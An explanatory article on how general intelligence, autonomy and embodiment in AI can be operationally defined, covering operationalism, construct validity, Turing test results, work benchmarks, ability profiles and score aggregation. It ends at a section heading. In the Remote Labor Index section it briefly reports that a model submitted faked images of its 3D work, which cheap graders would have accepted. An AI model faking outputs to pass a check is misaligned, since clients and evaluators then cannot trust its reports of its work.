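# Operational Definitions of General Intelligence, Autonomy and Embodiment in AI

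## What an operational definition is

An operational definition of a concept states which procedure to carry out and which result decides whether the concept applies. Such a definition would give people an agreed way to settle whether an AI system is generally intelligent, autonomous or embodied, which they often lack. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to an AI system with broad, roughly human-level ability, but people disagree about exactly what a system must do to qualify. There is similar disagreement about autonomy, the degree to which a system acts without human intervention, and embodiment, which means having a body or being in the close two-way contact with an environment that a body gives.

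The lack of an agreed operational definition of AGI became clear in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Franzen (2026) in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, OpenAI said that Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The consultancy Forrester agreed that AGI had arrived, but used its own definition. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* judges Astra to be "competent AGI", meaning a system that works effectively in a specific domain under close supervision, carries out related tasks over several days, and notices gaps in its own knowledge without reliably filling them.

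Astra does worse against the charter's wording. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models work that staff at Epoch AI, a research group, regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards Epoch sets for people. Astra averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models in a later round, including the successor GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard. One group's office tasks are a small sample of the economy, but a model that falls short of ordinary staff on them has not shown that it outperforms humans at most valuable work. So people who agree on every test score could still disagree about whether Astra is AGI. It is if success in one domain under close supervision is enough, and it is not, or not demonstrably, if the term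 requires high autonomy across most of the economy.

### Bridgman's proposal and the trouble with it

The idea that measurement fixes meaning comes from physics. In 1927 the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009). He had produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him, and every existing gauge broke down at those pressures. He had to devise new measures, and he had good reason to wonder what "pressure" meant where no instrument could register it. He was also influenced by Einstein's special relativity, in which whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on a procedure for judging it. Earlier physicists had used the word "simultaneous" without noticing that they had no such procedure.

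Bridgman's main example was length. We can measure a table by laying a ruler along it, but astronomers measure the distance to the moon by timing a light signal out and back. A signal to a distant star would not return within a lifetime, so that distance rests on a longer chain of inference. Bridgman held that these are different concepts and that, strictly, each should have its own name. For practical reasons, he let scientists keep a single word where two procedures overlap in range and give the same numbers there, within experimental error. He also wanted procedures specified in detail. Before measuring a moving streetcar, he wanted to know how the person with the measuring stick would get aboard, since a detail that made no difference for a stationary object might matter for a moving one.

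The standard objection is that this multiplies concepts without end. Temperature measured by mercury thermometer, by gas thermometer and by electrical resistance would be three separate quantities, and each new instrument would add another. The philosopher Carl Hempel called the result "practically unmanageable" and thought it defeated the purpose of science, which is to give a simple and unified account of what happens. Physicists also revise their measuring procedures as theory improves, but under Bridgman's rule they could not say that a new thermometer measures temperature better than the old one.

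A related difficulty, which matters more for AI, is that if the procedure is the concept, the procedure cannot be wrong. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, as a measure of the remaining gap between current AI and AGI. If "general intelligence" meant only a score on ARC-AGI-3, it would make no sense to ask whether the games measure general intelligence, and the two earlier versions of the benchmark would have measured two other things. Bridgman's concession about agreeing numbers does not help much, because agreement between instruments means something only to a person who already has an idea of what both are measuring. *Operationism again* points out that a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly can both read 37.

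Bridgman later wrote that his equation of meaning with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". Psychologists kept the practice of defining concepts operationally but eventually dropped the theory of meaning behind it. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, operationalised hunger as time since the last feeding. He needed something he could control in an experiment, and he did not deny that hunger is a feeling. Most people who now ask for an operational definition likewise want only a provisional statement of what will count as evidence that the concept applies.

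### Constructs

If a concept is more than its measurement, researchers have to show that the two match. Psychologists use the term "construct" for a property, such as intelligence or anxiety, that nobody can observe directly and that they infer from test results. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is supposed to measure. In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out how to check this when no single result can serve as the final standard. The researcher predicts which other tests should agree with the test, which groups should differ, and what should and should not change the score. If the predictions hold, confidence grows in both the test and the construct. If they fail, either the test or the theory behind it is wrong, and more work is needed to find out which. This approach also answers Hempel's worry, because several imperfect thermometers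 can measure one temperature when a theory of heat explains why they agree and where they differ.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) applies this approach to AI most literally, adapting the test batteries that psychologists use on people. It is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human cognition into broad abilities and narrower ones beneath them. It scores AI systems from 0% to 100% against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten domains. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory storage an especially weak spot. Newer models have since overtaken both, and the same method can be applied to them.

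Tests designed for humans may not be valid when a machine takes them. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that a century of test construction guarantees a repeatable procedure, but leaves open whether an item measures the same property in a machine as in a person. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, point out that a dataset may fail to isolate the ability it is meant to measure, or the model may have seen the answers in training. A sound test can also be too narrow. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, holds that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency but misses many other aspects of AGI.

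Chess is the best-known failure of this kind. As *What is AGI?* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) recounts, Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. They also cautioned that there might be a trick to chess, as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg. They were right about the trick, since the machines that overtook the best human players in the 1990s could do almost nothing else. Strong chess had looked like a fair sign of wider ability in people, but it was not a sign of wider ability in machines that acquired the skill differently.

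### Explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed replacing a vague word with an exact concept that does a particular job better, rather than trying to find out what the word really means. He called the replacement an explication. "Temperature", for example, is an explication of "warm". Zoologists did something similar with "fish", a word that once included whales. They gave up some of the everyday meaning and got a class of animals about which they could state many general truths. Carnap judged an explication by four standards, which Aguilera Briones applies to AGI: similarity to the original concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Improving an explication on one standard can make it worse on another. Truth is not among the standards, because an explication is judged by how well it serves a purpose.

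The requirements for a definition of AGI depend on its use. Aguilera Briones is concerned with public verdicts that could trigger a regulation or a contractual right, and these need a definition that lets independent judges reach the same answer. Forecasters need a quantity they can track over time. Regulators who want early warning can reasonably accept false alarms that would be intolerable in a contract, and people who only need a shared vocabulary can accept considerable vagueness. Two exact but incompatible definitions of AGI may therefore both be good, as long as people use each only for the purpose it suits.

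An operational definition must still be similar enough to the concept it replaces to be about the same thing. Forrester's "competent AGI" may suit a business planning its next few years, but it requires a system to be effective only in a specific domain, which drops most of what "general" was meant to convey.

### Definitions, tests and evidence

Proposals for deciding whether AGI has arrived differ in what a pass or a failure would establish. A definition states what the word means. ARC Prize, for example, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This definition includes no procedure for checking whether a system meets it, and nobody could test every human skill.

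A sufficient test specifies a procedure, but only a pass is conclusive. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed to say that AGI exists once a robot can enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn its degree. A pass would settle the question for anyone who accepts the test, but a system with more than adequate intellect might still fail because it lacked working hands.

A necessary condition can show that a system is not AGI, but not that it is. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 under its standard conditions, but has maintained since the launch that solving it would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It therefore celebrated Astra's results but declined to call the model AGI, pointing out that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. ARC Prize could arguably have gone further and concluded that Astra is not AGI,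 because the model scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and so has not yet solved the benchmark as ARC Prize expects an AGI to.

Evidence is weaker than either kind of test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). A person can agree that eight successes make AGI more likely and still deny that the system is AGI. A full operational definition must rule that out by specifying that a system has the defined property if and only if it passes the test.

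### Hidden parameters

Many definitions that look operational leave out choices needed to apply them. Aguilera Briones uses the example "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. These unstated choices are the definition's hidden parameters, and they can affect the verdict more than its stated wording does.

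Definitions differ in which humans they compare an AI with. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. Its human baseline, the performance it compares an AI with, is the median number of actions among the players who completed a given level. This excludes people who gave up, so the baseline is somewhat more demanding than "the average person" suggests. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and *A Definition of AGI* would use a well-educated adult. The same system could therefore be above average by one standard and below average by another.

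The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, but earned about two-thirds of the marks on Epoch's office work. Both are cognitive tasks, so anyone who chooses the tasks after seeing what a system can do largely decides whether it meets the definition.

A model takes a test inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down, and Astra's best score there was the 62.7% already mentioned. Astra reached 99.9% on the same games with a second harness, which preserved the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. As with Bridgman's streetcar, the result depended heavily on how the measurement was made. It is not obvious which harness gives the fairer comparison,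 though people keep their train of thought between moves, which favours the second. In a third set-up Astra could also write and run its own code, and ARC Prize cautions that its human players had no such tool. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including built-in tools, but concede that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

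An operational definition must also specify how to combine results from many tasks. With an average, excellent mathematics can make up for a poor memory. Burnell and colleagues instead propose a profile of ten faculties, in which a score below the human median on even one counts as a significant weakness. The same results could therefore meet a definition based on the average but not one based on the profile.

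### Where the term came from

Alan Turing proposed a test for machine thought in 1950, but the term AGI is much younger. Burnell and colleagues trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of Burnell's co-authors, coined the term independently in 2001. He suggested it for a book edited by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin that came out in 2007. In that book, AGI means systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve others that they did not know about when they were created.

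An early definition of general intelligence included autonomy, but later writers have disagreed on whether to keep it. OpenAI's charter kept it. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature*, left it out, arguing that current language models already qualify as generally intelligent and that "intelligence does not require autonomy". Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework grades autonomy separately from performance and generality. Embodiment has received less attention. Neither Gubrud's definition nor the 2007 book's mentions a body, although a system fit for nearly every operation that now needs a human would have to do a good deal of physical work, or direct something that could.

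## General intelligence as matching human performance

People are the only agreed example of general intelligence, so most definitions of AGI compare machines with them. Some compare conversation, others paid work, and others scores on a list of separate mental abilities. Models of the same generation have had very different results on these tests, partly because the tests compare them with different groups of people.

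### Turing's imitation game

Turing thought the question "can machines think?" was too vague to be worth arguing over, and in 1950 he proposed replacing it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. If the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the person, the machine passes. The conversation can cover almost any subject, so a trick that works on one topic should not be enough to pass. Turing argued that if people could not tell the two witnesses apart, they would have no grounds for calling only one of them intelligent.

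Machines failed this test for about 75 years. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, each of whom played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with the human and machine witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator chose it as the human, so a rate of 50% means the interrogators did no better than guessing.

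The machines were the language models GPT-4.5, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, along with ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check whether interrogators could spot a weak opponent. One version of the instructions told the model little more than to convince the interrogator that it was human. A longer version also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games and Llama won 56%. Without it, GPT-4.5 won 36% and Llama won 38%. ELIZA won 23%, and GPT-4o, which played only without the persona, won 21%. When Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute conversations, GPT-5 won 59% and Llama again won 56%.

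Machines have passed the Turing test, but their win rates are hard to interpret as a measure of intelligence. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, though it is far more capable by almost any other standard. The same model, GPT-4.5, won twice as often when it was given a character to play. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human witness, so a machine can lose by knowing too much. Bergen, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

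Jones and Bergen reject the claim that the models won only through tricks, arguing that every program needs some instructions and that a language model without any would admit to being an AI. To pass, a model also has to seem more human than an actual person in the same game at least half the time. These are good reasons to treat the result as evidence of humanlikeness, but they do little to connect humanlikeness with intelligence. Interrogators even chose GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they chose the real people, which makes sense only if they were comparing each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave.

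The game's outcome also depends on who judges and what score counts as a pass, neither of which Turing specified. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama were statistically indistinguishable from people when online workers judged them, but not when undergraduates did. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Treating that prediction as the standard sets the pass mark at a win rate of only 30%, which both models exceeded overall without the persona.

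In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues set the Turing test aside because in practice it often shows how easily people are fooled. They agree with Turing that whether a machine thinks is a separate question from what it can do, and they recommend defining AGI by what it can do.

### Work as the test

The AI researcher Nils Nilsson suggested in 2005 that the field replace Turing's test with an "employment test", which involves no deception. The test would measure progress towards human-level AI as the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Nilsson saw that engineers could raise this fraction by building a separate system for every job, so he wanted researchers to aim for a single system that could learn jobs through education and training, as people do.

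The definition in OpenAI's charter is close to Nilsson's idea, but it also requires systems to be highly autonomous and to "outperform humans" at "most economically valuable work". The wording has practical importance because OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft have attached contractual rights to AGI, but several of its terms are ambiguous. "Most" could mean most occupations, most tasks, most hours of work or most of what employers pay for, and these can differ when a few occupations employ a large share of workers. "Humans" could mean average workers in each job or the best ones. "Work" may or may not include physical labour. Morris and colleagues take OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 as a sign that it did not intend to include physical work.

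The charter also does not specify which year's economy it refers to. When machines take over a kind of work, its price tends to fall and people move into other work. A system that outperformed people at most of the work of 2018 might therefore fall short on the work people are paid for after it arrives. Fixing the list of jobs in advance would solve this, but the definition would gradually become less relevant as the economy changed.

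Morris and colleagues raise two further objections. Economic value may not capture everything people mean by intelligence, since artistic creativity and emotional understanding do not always have a price. A definition based on value also seems to require that somebody deploys the system, which law or ethics might prevent even if the system is capable enough. The second problem is easy to fix by asking what a system could do if people allowed it.

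Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a more exact economic test, in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. The result is easy to verify, but an AI could pass through a lucky investment, and most people of normal intelligence would fail. Morris and colleagues find the test narrower than the charter's definition, and they worry that a system with profit as its only target might pursue it in harmful ways.

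*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a practical employment test. It uses 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. An AI agent receives the original brief and files. Human evaluators then compare the agent's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

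In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Both companies have released stronger models since.

Part of the jump came from the way the evaluators ran the agents. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese article about the update, describes a harness in which a second agent plays a demanding client, opens the files, and sends the work back for correction until it accepts the work or the budget runs out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project and the other models $50, because it costs more to run. US export controls interrupted Fable 5's evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. If it had failed the remaining 22, its rate would have been 14.6%, still well ahead of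 the others.

The index is expensive to run because people have to do the grading. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with the data company Scale AI, tried automated graders that it had calibrated on older models, but these overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. 新智元 reports that in one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its model. Graders could notice this only by opening the model and looking at its geometry, so an employment test with a cheap grader would have accepted the work as worth paying for.

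A rate of 16.1% is not "most", and even a very high rate would not satisfy the charter. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require interaction with other people, and work such as search-engine optimisation whose results take time to appear. Their 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but note that its projects are well defined and relatively self-contained. An employee often has to find out what the project should be. The automation rate also counts a draw as a success, whereas the charter requires AI to "outperform" humans. The rate gives a $50 project the same weight as a $10,000 one, though Mazeika and colleagues report the dollar value of the completed projects separately. Because the median price is only $200,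 an agent could complete most of the projects and still earn less than half of the money.

AI systems have done much better on other tests of paid work. GDPval, which Brand and Burnham review alongside the Remote Labor Index, consists of shorter tasks from many professions. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that models were already near human parity on such tasks, including writing, web search and administration, when the best agent could complete only one freelance project in forty. Both benchmarks sample economically valuable work, so whether the charter's condition appears nearly met depends on which one is used.

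### DeepMind's grid of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, reviewed nine definitions of AGI, including Turing's test, the charter and Suleyman's proposal. They drew six principles from them:

1. A definition should concern what a system can do, and not how it does it. Consciousness and humanlike thinking are therefore not required.
2. It should require both generality and performance. A model that can attempt mathematics, law and poetry but is often wrong has only the first.
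3. It should cover cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical tasks, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, add to a system's generality but are not necessary.
4. It should depend on what a system has the potential to do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.
5. The test tasks should resemble things that people value in real life, even if such tasks are harder to grade.
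6. It should mark out stages on the way to AGI, as the levels of driving automation do for cars, and not just a finishing line.

These principles can conflict. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but they add that it may be only "Competent" in practice because most users cannot write the instructions that produce its best work. The rating therefore depends on whether one prioritises potential or realistic testing. The same question applies to GPT-4.5, which needed a well-chosen persona to perform at its best in the imitation game.

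The resulting framework is a grid with two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance compares a system with people who have the relevant skill, so English writing, for instance, is judged against adults who are fluent and literate in English. Generality is either narrow or general. A system reaches a given level in the general category if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. The grid's examples date from 2023.

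| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online crowd work by people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
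| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

The grid makes it easier to see when people mean different things by "AGI". Morris and colleagues place the claim that the language models of 2023 were already AGI at level 1. Most traditional definitions fit level 2, and the charter's threshold fits level 4 best. Someone who says AGI has arrived and someone who says it is far away may therefore both be right, if they are referring to different levels. Forrester's "competent AGI" shares a name with level 2 but requires much less.

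No human meets the standard for Level 2, because it compares a system with many people, each at the thing they are good at. A system would have to translate as well as the median translator, do accounts as well as the median accountant, and so on through most cognitive tasks.

The grid is still not an operational definition, because Morris and colleagues did not choose the tasks. They want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks, and they hesitate to say what percentage of it a system would have to pass. They expect the figure to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent despite failing at some tasks. Showing that a system has not reached a level is easier, because a tester only needs to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Without a fixed set of tasks or a pass mark, placing a current model in a row of the grid takes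 a good deal of judgement, and two careful people could place it differently.

### Profiles of abilities

A tester can try to measure the abilities underlying human tasks instead of sampling tasks from all of human life. *A Definition of AGI* takes ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and gives each ten percentage points, explicitly to reward breadth. The scores for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) are as follows.

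| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
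| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026 the project's website still gave scores for only these two models. Their scores on individual abilities are more informative than their totals. Mathematics rose from 4 points to full marks from the first model to the second, while long-term memory storage stayed at zero. A single test of academic knowledge would have shown the improvement but not the memory deficit.

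*A Definition of AGI* specifies what to test but does not supply a fixed set of questions. Anyone can assess a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This protects the definition against models that have seen the questions in training and should keep it usable for longer than an ordinary benchmark. However, two assessors who choose different questions may arrive at different scores, which is a weakness in a definition meant to settle arguments.

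Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, object that earlier efforts of this kind do not cover all of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with real people. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the others. *A Definition of AGI* counts sight and hearing as two of its ten abilities, whereas this list puts both under perception and includes attention, metacognition and social cognition as separate faculties.

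The assessment has three stages. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be unpublished, independently checked and varied in format, so that a high score does not depend on one style of question. Testers then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults with a secondary education, under the same conditions and with the same tools. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system might score above the median on all ten faculties, or reach the 99th percentile on all ten, which would mean it could match almost anyone in the sample at any of them.

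Burnell and colleagues have so far proposed a way to measure general intelligence, but they do not report scores for any system and say that good tests are missing for several faculties. To fill these gaps, they announced a contest that Google DeepMind started in March 2026, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Four of these five are not separate categories among the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*, so a model's results on the new tests could differ considerably from its score under that definition.

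### How to combine the scores

A system that earns full marks on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory storage has an arithmetic mean of (9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90%, which would put it close to human performance. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because one score is zero, so the nine full marks count for nothing. In practice, the system would probably do excellent work on tasks that fit into a day, but it would need a full briefing every morning and do poorly at a job that depends on what happened last month.

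*A Definition of AGI* adds up the scores, so it would give this system 90%. But it reserves the term "AGI" for 100%, which requires full marks on everything, whichever mean is used. The choice of mean therefore affects how far away AGI appears to be, but not which systems count as AGI. If the threshold were lowered to 90%, the choice would also affect which systems count, because a system that could not retain anything new would qualify when its scores were added up.

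The geometric mean also has problems. If the imaginary system's memory score rises from 0 to 1%, its overall score jumps from 0 to 63%, but a further rise to 10% brings the overall score only to 79%. Near zero, a small measurement error can change the overall score more than a large real difference elsewhere. The geometric mean can also hide progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, so both would get an overall score of 0, even though GPT-5 did better on seven of the ten abilities.

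Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, chose a geometric mean precisely because it penalises lopsided systems. His index has ten axes, each scored from 0 to 1: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, use of tools, self-revision, coordination with others, embodiment, accuracy about the world, and economic throughput. The mean is weighted, so that the index is

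C = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₁₀^w₁₀)^(1/W),

where each x is the score on an axis, each w is its weight, and W is the sum of the weights. Most axes have a weight of 1. Self-revision, the ability of a system to improve itself without human labelling, has 1.5, and embodiment has 0.5.

With a formula like this, the decision to include an axis can outweigh everything else. A program with no robot body would score zero on embodiment, which would make its whole index zero even if the axis had only half weight. Chojecki avoids this by setting the weight to 0 for software agents, which removes the axis and allows the same program to score close to 1. He makes no such exception for self-revision. The two lowest levels of his scale, scripted automation and ordinary AI agents, score zero on self-revision, so every system on those levels has an index of zero, however much the systems differ.

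Chojecki does not use the index alone to decide whether a system is AGI. "Full AGI" also requires a minimum score on every axis except embodiment, such as 0.9 for planning and 0.85 for memory, and further conditions, such as that the system keeps working without human repair when the software around it changes. Burnell and colleagues likewise compare a system with the human median on each faculty separately. Separate minimums are better for a yes-or-no verdict because they make clear which weaknesses are disqualifying, while an arithmetic mean is more useful for tracking progress from year to year. Separate minimums still involve some averaging, though, because testers have to compile each faculty's score from many tasks. A model that is excellent at remembering facts but hopeless at remembering events could end up with a respectable score for memory.

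### Which humans?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" does not define anything, because people differ by education, culture and access to tools, and there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to add up abilities and no fixed budget of time and resources for the comparison. He adds that even a comparison with a representative group would not capture generality, because human abilities are adapted to narrow circumstances. For example, people are bad at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines. He concludes that the phrase expresses a "sociological comparison".

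The first half of this argument is right about the phrase on its own, but it is much weaker against the definitions above that specify the humans used for comparison. Burnell and colleagues specify the sample, the tasks and the conditions, and Mazeika and colleagues compare each piece of work with that of the professional who was paid for it. Majumdar himself thinks that claims about AGI make sense once they specify the tasks, how often each kind comes up, the measure of performance and the resources allowed. A well-described human baseline provides much of this information. As for the second half, a definition of human-level AI does not have to imply competence at every conceivable problem. Even if the result is a sociological comparison, it may be the one that an employer or a government wants.

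Definitions that specify which humans a machine must match still differ, most importantly in whether it must match one person or many. *A Definition of AGI* compares the machine with a single well-educated adult, and explicitly not with the combined knowledge and skills of all such adults. The Remote Labor Index compares it with a different specialist for each project. This partly explains why the results differed so much in October 2025, when the Center for AI Safety helped publish both. GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI on the first measure, while no agent could do more than 2.5% of the work on the second. A random educated adult would also fail most of the Remote Labor Index projects, since few people can do both architecture and animation to a professional standard.

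The median can hide the same difference. By definition, half of the people in a sample are above the median on any one faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. They are related, so the true share is larger, but still well under half. Most people would therefore show what Burnell and colleagues call significant cognitive weaknesses in a machine. A system that beat the median on every faculty would be more evenly capable than nearly everyone it was compared with, so "human-level" would understate its performance.

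### Whether human abilities fit machines

The other main objection is to the list of abilities itself. The list is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests together when the same people tend to do well on them. People who are good at one mental test also tend to be good at others, so an hour of testing can reveal a fair amount about a person. But these patterns describe how people differ from one another, and machines need not show them. Chess programs did not, and neither does GPT-5, which gets full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage.

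*A Definition of AGI* tests many narrow abilities separately, so it does not need to assume that a machine that reasons well also has a good memory. Its ten headings serve as a checklist of things people can do, which is useful even if the abilities are unrelated. But a similar problem arises within each ability, because a test samples only part of it. A few history questions can show how much history a person knows because of how people usually learn it. Testers would have to establish separately whether those questions can also show how much a model knows.

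Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some parts of human cognition will turn out not to matter for machines, and that machines will have abilities people lack, such as the laser sensing that some already use. They offer their list as a starting point for revision and say that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks. That is the right kind of check. There would be good reason to keep attention on the list if a weakness in it predicted which freelance projects a model would fail, and little reason to count that weakness against the model otherwise.

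Researchers disagree more fundamentally about what counts as a missing ability. *A Definition of AGI* focuses on underlying abilities and treats success on tasks that a system could solve by "compensatory strategies" as unreliable evidence. Burnell and colleagues focus on what a system accomplishes, including with tools, although they acknowledge that a model that looks up a historical date has demonstrated search, not memory. Similarly, a model that keeps good notes may complete a month-long project without long-term memory. Whether that counts as a weakness depends on how often the notes prove inadequate, which is easier to learn from the project than from a memory test.

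## General intelligence as the ability to learn new things

A system can match people on many tasks because its developers trained it on very similar ones. Its performance on them is then weak evidence of how it would handle a task nobody had prepared it for. Some researchers therefore define intelligence by how well a system learns. By their definitions, a program that plays perfect chess but could never learn draughts has very little intelligence.

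### Universal intelligence

In 2007 Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a definition meant to cover any agent, whether animal, human or machine. In the wording that Ng (2025) quotes in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze, a card game or a job. Legg and Hutter turned the sentence into a formula:

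Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
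- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for most.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

An agent needs to learn to do well across environments because it isn't told which one it is in. It has to find out by acting, and it usually gets less reward while it does. An agent with a fixed routine may do perfectly in the one environment that suits the routine but badly in almost all others, so its total score is low.

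Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a short program that goes through environments in order until it finds one with a complexity above a million bits, then simulates that one. But the short program would be far less than a million bits long, so the environment's complexity would have to be below a million bits, a contradiction. The length of any program that simulates an environment is an upper limit on that environment's complexity, but there is no general way to rule out a shorter program.

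Ng raises a different difficulty, which is that some intelligent behaviour has no clear environment or reward. An image generator, for example, takes a description and returns a picture. A tester could treat the user's approval as the reward, but then the measurement would depend largely on which users the tester had in mind.

### The choice of reference machine

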